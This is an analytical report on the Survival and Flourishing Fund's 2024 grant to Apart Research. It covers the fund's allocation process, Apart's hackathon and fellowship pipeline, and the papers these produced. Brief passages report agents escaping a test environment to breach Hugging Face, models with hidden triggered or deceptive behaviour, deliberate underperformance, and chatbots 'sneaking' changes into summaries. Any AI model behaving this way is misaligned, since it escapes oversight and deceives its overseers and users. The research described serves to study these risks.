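# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for Apart Research's hackathons and fellowships

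## The 2024 grant and how the fund decided it

Apart Research is a nonprofit that brings newcomers into AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It runs weekend research hackathons, called Sprints, and a remote, part-time mentored programme, the Apart Fellowship. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, grant Apart $294,000 as general support, which Apart may spend on any of its work. Readers therefore can't attribute the grant to the Sprints or the Fellowship specifically, and have to judge it by Apart's work as a whole.

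The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations. It publishes recommendations, and other entities pay the grants. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for the oldest round, in late 2019, and $19.86 million for the main 2024 round. The total for all rounds, including $34.92 million in 2025, is about $146 million.

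Tallinn was the only "Funder" in the main 2024 round, SFF's term for a donor whose money the evaluators help direct. Other donors have joined in the past. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) also names the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. A Funder helps choose the evaluators and can adjust the final amounts. Tallinn can also make grants that the evaluators did not endorse.

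The grant was to go to Apart's fiscal sponsor in 2024, Ashgro Inc., a registered charity that receives and administers money for projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a sponsor or host that has it. Ashgro is the receiving charity, alone or jointly, for five of the projects on the 2024 list. The list gives the grant's purpose as "General support of Apart Research", so the money is reserved for Apart, which can use it for any of its work. Every other grant on the list is also for general support, so the wording is SFF's standard practice and doesn't reflect a particular judgment of Apart.

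### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and calls the evaluators Recommenders. For each application, a Recommender sets a curve, called the marginal value function, that gives the value of one more dollar at every level of funding, rather than scoring the applicant or voting yes or no. The curve normally falls as funding rises. For example, a small group's first dollars might pay a salary without which it would close, while its 300,000th might pay for something it could do without. If v(x) is the value of the next dollar to an applicant that already has x dollars, the value of a grant of size G is the area under the curve from 0 to G.

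Tallinn also sets curves for the Recommenders, which show how much he values each additional dollar that he lets a given Recommender direct. A Recommender whose judgement he values more can end up directing more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained the next steps most clearly when it announced the results of its second round of that year. An algorithm goes round the Recommenders in turn, allotting money according to each person's curves. The Recommenders look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

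In an invented example of the effect, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $60,000 to divide among three applicants, P, Q and R. The funder trusts them equally, so each directs $30,000. The software allocates the money in steps of $10,000 and takes into account what an applicant has already received from either Recommender. The numbers below are the values, in arbitrary points per dollar, that each Recommender assigns to each successive $10,000 an applicant receives.

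| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on P | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana on Q | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ana on R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben on Q | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben on R | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to P, which she values at 10 points. Ben gives $10,000 to R, which he values at 9. On the second turn, Ana chooses P again (8) and Ben chooses R again (7). On the third, Ana stays with P because she values a third slice for P at 6 and a first slice for Q at 5. Ben values another slice for R at 5 and a first slice for Q at 6, so he picks Q. P ends with $30,000, R with $20,000 and Q with $10,000. Q received the least even though it was the only applicant both of them rather liked. Ben rated P the weakest of the three, and Ana thought R worthless.

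The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system, by design, generally favours whatever at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

In the 2024 round, some of the money was assigned to the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The average is weighted so that each Recommender has equal influence, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Suppose this evaluator joins Ana and Ben with an extra $20,000 and takes its two turns after Ben's first and second. At its first turn, P and R hold $10,000 each. The average value of the next slice is 5 for P (Ana's 8 and Ben's 2), 5.5 for Q (5 and 6) and 3.5 for R (0 and 7), so it funds Q. It funds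 Q again on its second turn, which gives Ben less reason to do so, and he spends his last $10,000 on R. P still gets $30,000 from Ana but nothing from the simulated evaluator. Apart's result in 2024 followed this pattern.

SFF also split the 2024 round into three tracks. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), the Main Track worked as earlier rounds had, with six Recommenders and a planned $3 million to $10 million. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks each had three Recommenders and a planned $1 million to $3 million. The Freedom Track sought work on matters such as free speech, privacy and self-government, and the Fairness Track sought work on monopoly, discrimination and access to the benefits of AI. Applicants could flag their application for either track, but all twelve Recommenders could consider every eligible application.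 SFF required them only to skim each one because their time was limited. An applicant's total was the sum of what the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean recommended.

### Speculation Grants

Applicants normally first needed a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that one person can approve. SFF began requiring applicants to request one in 2024. Applications closed on July 1, 2024, and the approvers, whom SFF now calls Speculators, had until July 17 to make grants that would count for the round. By February 2025, about 40 people had this role, and Tallinn provided their combined budget of around $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

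A Speculation Grant is an advance on the grant recommended in the later round. If an applicant has received Y dollars in Speculation Grants and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, Z − Y). The applicant ends up with the larger of Y and Z.

Speculators have a stake in choosing well because the Recommenders reassess their grants in the next round. In SFF's example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The Recommenders later judge that grant to be worth as much as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's best dollar. If Tallinn sets the payback at three times that value, $99,000 returns to the budget, bringing it to $249,000. The budget determines how far SFF will follow the Speculator's advice next time, and none of it belongs to the Speculator. So when Speculators recommend a grant, they are partly predicting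 that the Recommenders will like the applicant.

### Apart's row in the 2024 table

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 listing for Apart is shown below. MATS Research, a larger programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, is included for comparison.

| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total | Speculation Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | $294,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $294,000 | ($20,000) |
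| MATS Research | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $639,000 | ($55,000) |

By the rule above, the $20,000 in parentheses counts towards Apart's $294,000, which leaves $274,000 to pay after the round. For the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, on the same list, the Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation. The round recommended $32,000, but the lab already had a Speculation Grant of $480,000, so SFF meant it to have only the $480,000. Apart's Speculation Grant was an ordinary one. About half of the nearly eighty entries show a grant of exactly $10,000 or $20,000, and these amounts look more like a way to admit applicants to the round than a considered judgement of how much each should get.

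Apart's share was about 1.5% of the $19.01 million SFF recommended in the whole round, and about 2.5% of the Main Track's $11.78 million. Twenty applicants got more in total, and fourteen got more in the Main Track alone. MATS got a little over twice as much as Apart. That ratio doesn't measure relative merit, because the curves show the value of each additional dollar. A Recommender could think equally well of two programmes and still give more to the one with more unfunded plans.

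The three zeros reflect less badly on Apart than they might seem to. Thirteen other applicants also received all their money from the Main Track, including MATS, Palisade Research ($586,000), which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy ($522,000). Apart's programmes also have no obvious link to the Freedom or Fairness objectives. The zero from the Synthetic Mean is harder to interpret. It could mean that most Recommenders saw little value in Apart or equally, as with applicant P, that money already allotted had pushed the value of Apart's next dollar below that of its rivals. The curves would settle the question, but SFF does not publish them with its results.

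SFF also did not say who backed Apart. Three of the six Main Track Recommenders agreed to be named: the writer Scott Alexander; Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus. The other three stayed anonymous. If the six had directed equal shares, each would have had nearly $2 million, so Apart's $294,000 could have come from one enthusiast using about 15% of a share, or from six mildly favourable people. The announcement gives no reasons for any grant, though Recommenders may publish their own inputs. No Recommender asked to publicly disown the grant to Apart, which is a small piece of evidence about their views. SFF marks each such request with an asterisk, and the Charter Cities Institute, on the same list, has two.

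SFF's list also doesn't confirm that the recommended grants were paid. SFF warned that some might not happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalise, and it generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. It tentatively planned to announce results in September or October 2024, with payment three weeks to three months later, so the remaining $274,000 would have reached Ashgro by about January 2025. Accounts from Apart or Ashgro could confirm that it arrived.

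### Apart in the other rounds

Of SFF's six general rounds from 2022 to 2025, only the 2024 round recommended a grant to Apart. Apart is not on the list that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) published for the first half of 2022, nor in the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) or *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). It is also missing from the results for the second half of 2023 and for 2025. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, an early list of Speculation Grants, does not include it either.

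The list for the second half of 2023 also covers $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme whose largest funder was Tallinn. Lightspeed made many small grants to individuals and events, including $9,000 for an "Agency Foundations Hackathon". The Survival and Flourishing Fund named no host for the hackathon and left the receiving charity to be announced, so the entry could help someone trace Apart's early income but cannot be counted as a grant to Apart.

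| Round | Expected total | Apart | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $8.06 million | not listed | not listed |
| 2022, second half | $10 million | not listed | not listed |
| 2023, first half | $21 million | not listed | not listed |
| 2023, second half | $21.29 million | not listed | $885,000 |
| 2024 | $19.86 million | $294,000 | $639,000 |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | not listed | $289,000 |

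The 2023 figure for MATS is a Speculation Grant that overrode smaller recommendations. The figure excludes a separate $282,300 from Lightspeed for MATS London Ltd.

Apart's absence in 2025 was not necessarily a refusal. Apart may not have applied, or it may have applied without winning a Speculation Grant, in which case the Recommenders may never have looked at it. Or the Recommenders may have looked and found better uses for the money. SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so an outsider cannot tell which happened. The process is also noisy. MATS's recommendation fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025 while the round as a whole grew by about three quarters, and none of the three publicly named Main Track Recommenders of 2024 is among the four named for 2025. SFF acknowledges that the outcome of each round varies with who reviews it.

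SFF's evaluators do not seem to have lost interest in training programmes altogether. In 2025 the fund recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work part-time on research projects, and $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which runs a research fellowship. Most of each sum was a matching pledge, which pays out only when the recipient raises money elsewhere.

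SFF also funds work outside its general rounds. In 2024 it ran a separate $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce agreements about AI, and it set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without applications. For 2026, SFF planned to recommend $20 million to $40 million. Main Round results were due in September, and results for three themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement were due by the end of November. Apart's work fits the Main Round best, but its 2024 grant would give it no claim to funding there, because SFF requires a new application each time and brings in new Recommenders to read it.

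## How a weekend hackathon project becomes a fellowship paper

A project starts at a Sprint, which anyone can join. Apart Research invites the teams with the best reports to the Studio to develop their ideas, and takes some of them into the Apart Fellowship to write a paper. In a November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart explained that it wanted many people to enter but only a few to continue to the end. An experienced physicist or software engineer can try AI safety research over a weekend without moving city or leaving a job, and Apart then spends its staff time on the people whose work looks strongest. Apart calls it "a feature" that people leave after a Sprint or the Studio, because they still gain some research experience and a report they can show to others.

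Teams don't apply separately for the Studio, and Apart tells them that "your hackathon output is your application". According to Apart's fellowships page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, as of May 2026 Apart usually invited the top 5% to 20% of Sprint projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants advanced to the Fellowship. These rates imply that 2% to 8% of Sprint projects reach the Fellowship, but the estimate is rough because the first rate is for projects and the second is for people.

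### The weekend

The AI Incident Response Sprint of September 11 to 13, 2026, is a useful example because one of its judges wrote a detailed account. Apart ran it with CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. It focused on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to allai.events' *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026), a listing for a small local site in Toronto, the aim was to turn the public evidence into response methods that defenders and regulators could use.

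The sign-up form for the next Sprint, on December 11 to 13, requires only a name, an email address and a location, according to Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026). People can add a LinkedIn profile or describe their experience in AI safety, and "No prior experience" is one of the answers. For the November Sprint, announced in Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), people also had to fill in the LinkedIn and Google Scholar fields, though they could enter "N/A". So Apart collects some information about credentials, even though it says it doesn't select on them.

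The organisers divide each Sprint into tracks, and teams choose among them. The December Sprint has three: collecting traces of real AI agents, simulating agents whose controller is known, and working out whether a human is steering an agent. According to *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026), each of the four tracks at a biosecurity Sprint in April 2026 had a sponsor that also supplied mentors and judges. That Sprint's organisers ruled out tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, and planned to check every report for dangerous information before publishing it.

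*Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the announcement of a 2024 Sprint, shows how a weekend runs. Participants gathered at 7 pm Central European Time on Friday for an introduction and an expert talk, and split into teams. They started work at 8:30 pm and had until 4 am on Monday, about 55 hours. Reviewers then had about two and a half days before the awards ceremony on Wednesday afternoon.

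Participants work online or at a local hub, and the help they get varies. Apart said in November 2025 that each team received $400 of free computing from its partners, and everyone at the December 2026 Sprint is due to get $500 in credits from a sponsor. A hub can also provide mentors. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* is an organiser's account of one of 17 hubs at a 2026 Sprint for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. On the Friday, 33 people came to a rented house, where six visiting speakers also acted as mentors, and other mentors helped online. As far as the organiser knew, no other hub had expert mentors available all weekend.

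Teams at the Bogotá hub submitted 11 of the Sprint's 216 reports and won four of its 13 awards. With so few reports, luck or unusually strong participants could explain the result. But if the mentoring helped, the work Apart bases its selections on partly reflects where a team spent the weekend.

At the end of the hackathon, each team uploads a PDF report and a short summary, and can add code and slides. The Global South Sprint asked for four to eight pages. In a comment on *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, a hackathon organiser, apparently from Apart, recommended giving participants a template that lists everything they need to submit. The organiser also stressed getting the judging criteria right, because participants use them to decide what to prioritise.

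*Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) reports that 971 people signed up for the September Sprint and Apart received 234 entries. These figures don't give a completion rate, because sign-ups are people and entries mostly come from teams. The rate would be 24% if every entry came from one person and 96% if every entry came from a team of four. Apart could work out the real figure, because its submission form has fields for each team member's name.

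### How judges score the reports

Tim Schipper judged in September and received eight reports. Apart suggested spending 20 to 30 minutes on each, including written feedback. At that rate, reviewing all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours and require about 30 judges with eight reports each.

Judges score each report from 1 to 5 on three dimensions: its potential impact and originality, the quality of the execution, and the clarity of the presentation. They are supposed to score these independently. Under Apart's public rubric, a 3 means "solid hackathon work", roughly what a competent team can do in a weekend. Apart expects no more than about 5% to 10% of projects to earn a 5 on any dimension. A report must acknowledge its limitations to get a 3 for execution. Judges also write an anonymous critique for the team. Apart aims to send feedback to everyone, but a team may get none if its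 judge doesn't file a review.

Schipper worried that his standard would change as he read, so he copied the rubric word for word, asked the same questions of every report, and let each question affect only one score. He also wrote a sentence explaining each project's result, so that he could compare later reports with it. Before submitting the scores, he ran a script that compared the first four reports with the last four.

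| Average score | First four reports | Last four reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and originality | 2.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |
| Execution | 2.25 | 2.50 | +0.25 |
| Presentation | 2.50 | 3.25 | +0.75 |

Schipper concluded that his standard for presentation had dropped by three quarters of a level. He had read seven of the reports in one long evening and the eighth the next day.

The averages alone are weak evidence for this. Schipper's eight presentation scores were one 1, one 2, four 3s and two 4s. There are 70 ways to divide those reports into a first four and a last four, and in 36 of them the averages differ by at least 0.75. A judge whose standard never changed would therefore see a gap this large about half the time if he read the reports in random order. Schipper also reread the first four reports and decided that he had been too harsh on two of them. This is better evidence,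 though he already knew what the script had found, which may have influenced him. His standard probably moved somewhat, but eight reports are too few to tell by how much.

Even a smaller shift could matter for selection. Averaged over the three dimensions, the later reports scored half a point higher, and 21 of Schipper's 24 scores were a 2, 3 or 4. If the whole difference were drift, two equally good reports could end up half a point apart because one was judged later. An outstanding project would probably still reach the Studio, but one near the cutoff might not.

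Having several judges read each report, in different orders, would reduce the problem. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues expected more than 40 judges and 100 teams at the April Sprint. If 40 judges had each read eight reports, each of 100 reports would have had about three readers.

Apart has also tried a statistical correction. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, an account of an earlier Sprint with 11 entries, explains that the organisers chose winners with an "LME model", short for linear mixed-effects, that took reviewer bias into account. In a simple model of this kind, the score that judge j gives report i is

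score(i, j) = q(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

where q(i) is the quality of the report, b(j) is how generous the judge usually is, and e(i, j) is the remaining error. When judges have some reports in common, the model can estimate how generous each one is and subtract it. This helps with a judge who is generous all weekend. It doesn't help with one who becomes generous around midnight, unless the model also includes the order in which the judge read the reports.

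Prizes follow the scores only loosely. In November the global prizes totalled $4,000, with $2,000 for first place and $200 each for fourth and fifth, while a hub in Los Angeles had another $4,000 and held its own audience vote. The Global South Sprint reserved three of its six winning places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa, so a report could win without being among the six best overall. Winners in November and December also get a "fellowship fast-track" and introductions to mentors. When the Bogotá organiser wrote the account of the Global South Sprint, Apart had announced the prizes but was still choosing people for its later programmes.

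### From the Studio to a paper

At its usual rates, Apart would invite 12 to 47 of the September Sprint's 234 projects to the Studio, and roughly 5 to 19 would reach the Fellowship.

Apart Research's *Blogpost*, undated instructions from when the organization still used the name Apart Lab, gave teams 13 to 15 days after their invitation to turn their report into a polished blog post. Apart's Studio team reviewed the post, gave feedback and decided which of the invited teams to admit. The reviewers wanted clearer plots, a comparison with the most similar earlier work, more samples and an analysis of uncertainty. They warned teams against changing the method, because teams that did so would probably take on too much.

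Accepted teams then spent about four weeks writing a formal research proposal, according to *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, an Apart Research guide from the same period. They largely directed themselves, but they could use Apart's templates and tutorials, book feedback sessions with staff on the chat platform Discord, and fill in a short progress form each week.

Apart invites the teams with the most suitable proposals to the Fellowship. According to the guide, at this stage it considers commitment, remote teamwork and available time as well as output, and it may place especially reliable people on other teams when it turns down their own proposal. This seems sensible for a project that lasts months. But the Fellowship takes at least 10 hours a week and by default pays no stipend, so some capable people will drop out because they can't spare that much unpaid time.

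As of May 2026, the Fellowship lasted 12 to 24 weeks, and it usually took four to eight months to get from the Sprint to the end of the Fellowship. Fellows get a research project manager, computing resources, conference travel and help with grant applications, and they are lead authors on the resulting papers. Apart relies mainly on its project managers and uses relatively little of outside experts' time, so it can support more teams than it has senior mentors for. However, fellows get less expert guidance than they would in a programme built around mentors, such as MATS.

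Apart and the judges it picks make all the decisions until a team submits its paper to a conference, where reviewers decide whether to accept it.

Some projects reach an academic event much sooner. In January 2026, a Sprint on manipulation by AI produced 70 projects, and the organisers invited the top teams to present posters at a workshop in Paris on February 26, less than seven weeks later. Apart also said in 2025 that many Studio proposals had become workshop papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, without going through the Fellowship. Workshop contributions and full conference papers can differ a lot in the amount of work and level of review, so anyone judging Apart's publications should check which kind each one is.

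In one documented case, Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) thank Apart for hosting the AI Forecasting Hackathon, where their project began, and "Apart Labs" for help with funding and research. They write that the work would not have been possible without this support. People tend to be generous in acknowledgements, so this is better evidence that Apart kept supporting the project after the weekend than that the project would have failed without that help.

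### Changes since the 2024 grant

Apart has changed the later stages several times, and older pages use "Apart Lab" for both the Studio and the Fellowship. In a 2025 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, for example, Apart called the final stage the "Lab Fellowship".

| Date | What followed a Sprint |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Fellowship only |
| 2025, Manifund appeal | Four-week Studio, then Fellowship of three to six months |
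| November 2025 | Studio of four to six weeks, then Fellowship of four to six months |
| May 2026 | Write-up of two to three weeks, Studio of about five weeks, then Fellowship of 12 to 24 weeks |
| November and December 2026 | Fellowship for selected teams, with the timetable given in the invitation |

Apart added the Studio in late 2024, after SFF closed applications for that year's round. Unless Apart described its plan for the Studio in its application, the Recommenders were assessing a path that led straight from Sprint to Fellowship. Apart mentions only the Fellowship when describing the follow-up to the last two Sprints of 2026. It may have merged the Studio into the Fellowship or left it out of a short summary.

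Apart now also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which another organisation defines the research and supplies mentors while Apart handles recruitment and management. These projects last about 16 weeks. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* announced one with Atlas Computing in 2026, on methods for specifying what AI-written code should do and checking that it does it. Some partnered programmes recruit through a Sprint, but others take ordinary applications. The form for Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* asks applicants to rank three projects, explain their interest and share a work sample. Apart's claim that it selects people on their Sprint output therefore doesn't apply to all its fellows.

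By October 2026, Apart also had a Research Division that studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI, builds tests for it and evaluates models. Apart Research's *About* lists eight staff. Four are research scientists or evaluation engineers, one coordinates the Sprints and one leads the Fellowship. A year earlier, Apart had reported about four full-time staff in total. A donor who gives general support now is funding Apart's own research as well as its training of newcomers, unless other funders pay for the whole division.

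Between late October and early December 2026, Apart added another programme, Grand Challenges, to its website. It describes the Grand Challenges as research programmes on hard open problems in AI safety.

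## What the programmes have produced and how to check the counts

In October 2026, Apart Research counted more than 50 Sprints, 8,700 participants, 1,700 projects, 100 fellows and 60 publications. A year earlier, it had claimed less than a third as many projects and just over a third as many publications. Growth probably explains most of the rise in projects, but Apart has probably also widened what it counts as a publication.

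The older figures come from Apart's own appeals and event pages. Apart Research gave totals on Manifund around the start of 2024 and new ones there in spring 2025. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, Apart's chief executive, updated them for donors in November 2025 in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025). Apart posted another set on the events site Meetup in early 2026.

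| | Sprints | Participants | Projects | Fellows | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 6 in 2023 |
| Spring 2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | not given | 105 | 22 peer-reviewed |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 peer-reviewed |
| Early 2026 | 55 "events" | 6,000+ | not given | not given | 22 peer-reviewed |
| October 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 100+ | 60+ |

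Apart took three years to collect its first 485 projects and less than one to collect the next 1,200. Three Sprints in 2026 account for 520 of these: 70 in January, 216 at the Global South Sprint and 234 in September. The November 2025 figures also appeared during a Sprint with over 1,000 participants. If Apart had already counted those people but not their reports, about 4,700 participants produced the extra projects, or roughly four per project. The September 2026 Sprint had almost the same ratio of sign-ups to entries, so the jump is plausible even if Apart did not change its definitions.

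The participant total needs more care, because many people sign up and never submit anything. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) lists 153 sign-ups for one event, about 60 people who submitted and 23 entries. If Apart's 8,700 participants are sign-ups and the same share submitted, about 3,400 people submitted a report. At the sprint's average of 2.6 people per entry, Apart's 1,700 projects would give about 4,400. Both estimates count anyone who took part twice as two people, so the number who did some research is probably three or four thousand at most.

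Apart Research's reported number of fellows has barely changed since spring 2025, probably because Apart stopped updating it. The Fellowship kept running during that time. Apart had reported growth from 17 to 35 fellows between the first and third quarters of 2024, and even a much smaller intake since then would have taken the total well past 105.

Apart's publication count was also out of date by November 2025. JaimeRV repeated the spring figure of 22 but listed a NeurIPS main conference paper and four NeurIPS workshop papers since June. That makes at least 23 peer-reviewed papers, or 27 if the 22 already included workshop papers. To get from 27 to 60 by October 2026, Apart would have needed about three acceptances a month. It now labels the count "Publications in AI safety" and no longer says "peer-reviewed", so the new total may well include preprints and reports. Apart has counted unaccepted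 papers before. At the start of 2024, it said its fellows had published six papers in 2023, of which conferences or workshops had accepted three.

The public index doesn't resolve this. An unofficial copy of Apart Research's research page from about June 2026 lists only 13 papers, none later than November 2024. One is "Sleeper Agents", a study led by Anthropic about deceptive models that keep their behaviour through safety training. Apart presumably lists it because a co-author had a link to the organisation. That is reasonable for a research page, but the paper isn't an output of the Sprints or the Fellowship in the way a fellow's own paper is.

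### Checking individual papers

A reader can check a paper by looking up its title on the website of the conference that supposedly accepted it. The website should show whether the paper was in the main conference or a workshop. The authors' affiliations, usually on the first page, show who worked at or with Apart, and the acknowledgements often name the hackathon and the funders. Comparing the paper's date with the grant's shows whether the grant could have funded it. A paper from 2023 may have helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders, but the later grant can't have paid for it.

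The venue matters most for the early papers. In its appeal at the start of 2024, Apart Research introduced data scientist Alex Foote as lead author of a hackathon project that became "a publication at ICLR 2023". ICLR is one of the main machine learning conferences. Elsewhere in the appeal, Apart listed its fellows' ICLR and NeurIPS papers as workshop papers, so Foote's was probably one too, which is still a good result for a weekend project.

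DarkBench holds up much better. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how readily chatbots use "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people against their own intentions. They defined six, including bias towards the developer's own products and "sneaking", where a chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase. They wrote example prompts by hand, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results, ending with 660 prompts. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged all 9,240 conversations.

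On average, the judges found the dark pattern in 48% of conversations. Rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%.

The team wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the 48% doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary conversations. Comparisons between models are more useful, though the judging models came from three of the companies whose models the team tested, and Gemini was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in its own family. The team also goes too far in writing that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of the relevant conversations and Mistral 7B in 1%, but testing a model's outputs can't show what its developer intended.

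The organisers of ICLR 2025 chose DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues, for a talk (an "oral"), as the conference's page for the paper confirms. On the first page of the published version, three of the six authors give Apart as their affiliation, one gives METR, which evaluates AI models, and two are independent. They write in the acknowledgements that the work originated in Apart's Sprints, and thank Apart for computing and the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work, for money.

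The Sprints deserve some credit for DarkBench, but newcomers didn't write it alone. Its first author, Esben Kran, co-founded Apart and was its director. Jord Nguyen's path looks more like the one Apart describes to donors. Nguyen was on a winning team at the 2024 democracy Sprint, whose project was about models with harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears, and then became one of DarkBench's joint lead authors.

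The 2024 grant can't have paid for much of the research, because ICLR's deadline for 2025 papers was at the start of October 2024, when Apart would have had at most the $20,000 Speculation Grant. The rest of the grant may have helped pay for revisions or for staff time around the conference. The authors don't mention SFF, but this is weak evidence either way, because researchers often leave an organisation's general funders out of their acknowledgements.

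DarkBench has had some use outside Apart. Liu, Jing and colleagues extended the benchmark in *DarkBench+* because they thought existing tests neglected reasoning models and mostly covered a single language. Nearly all of them work at China People's Police University, and none lists Apart as an affiliation. According to JaimeRV, DarkBench also led the EU AI Office to invite Kran to advise on tests for manipulation. Akash Kundu, another joint lead author of DarkBench, is now an evaluations engineer at Apart, whose research division works on the same subject.

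Philip Quirke's work is further from immediate use, but it shows what a career changer can do. JaimeRV describes Quirke as an IT professional who had no AI experience before Apart. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied how a very small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adds two numbers. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions. It then answered new questions with little error, so it hadn't just memorised the answers.

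People usually add from right to left, but this model has to output the leftmost digit first, before it has written anything to the right. Quirke and Barez found that, for a middle digit of the answer, it combines three pieces of information:

- the sum of the two digits in that column
- whether the column to the right sums to 9, or to 10 or more
- whether the column after that produces a carry

A separate attention head, a component that moves information between positions, handles each one. When the researchers disabled the head that sums the digits, the average error on questions without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

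This explanation predicts that the model will fail when a carry passes through two columns that each sum to 9. The model can handle 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one such column. In 445 + 555, the carry passes through two, and the model doesn't use digits far enough to the right to detect where it started. Quirke and Barez tested such cases and found the high error they expected. However, they write that they had no experimental confirmation of how the model's last stage combines the three results. Their model also has only one layer and only does addition, so it is much simpler than a commercial chatbot.

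The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and both authors, Quirke and Barez, list Apart as an affiliation, but that doesn't establish that the project began at a Sprint. The 2024 grant can't have supported the paper, because they first posted it in October 2023. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), shows that the research continued, but it is weaker evidence of outside interest than DarkBench+.

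Each of these papers adds one to Apart's total, as does any other publication, whatever its use for safety. Apart has also pointed to citations. In the 2025 forum thread *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, someone answering for Apart listed dozens of citing organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also Ubisoft and the Space Telescope Science Institute. A citation can be a passing reference, so it would be more useful to know how people used the work. JaimeRV reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used Apart's method for detecting models that deliberately underperform, and that Apart presented its criticism of Meta's cybersecurity tests to Meta's own team. If Anthropic or the institute described how it used the detection method, a donor would learn more from that than from another ten papers.

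Apart has acknowledged some of this risk. In its early appeal, it said the programmes could fail because of poor "research taste" (judgement about which questions matter), and it planned to seek outside advice and peer review. In 2025, it added that its research might fall behind the field's priorities and that hackathons might yield fewer new ideas over time.

### How much a weekend can produce

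In the 2025 thread, Apart's representative replied to the view that "Apart just does hackathons". The representative said that most staff hours went into the later stages, and that between 9 and 15 Apart researchers had presented at each of the three latest major AI conferences. This is a fair defence of Apart as a whole, but it doesn't answer the natural suspicion that the other 1,700 or so projects are shallow because they were done in a weekend. Apart itself calls them "pilot experiments".

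The hackathon projects vary a lot. At the democracy Sprint, one winning team built a tool that identified misinformation and drafted replies to counter or amplify it. Kran, as a judge, thought the obvious next step was to find out whether the replies were accurate. Another team generated fake public comments on US regulations and asked 38 people whether they could tell them from real ones. The participants were very unsure, and Kran told the team it had enough data for a paper. Kran was also running Apart at the time, so this praise isn't independent.

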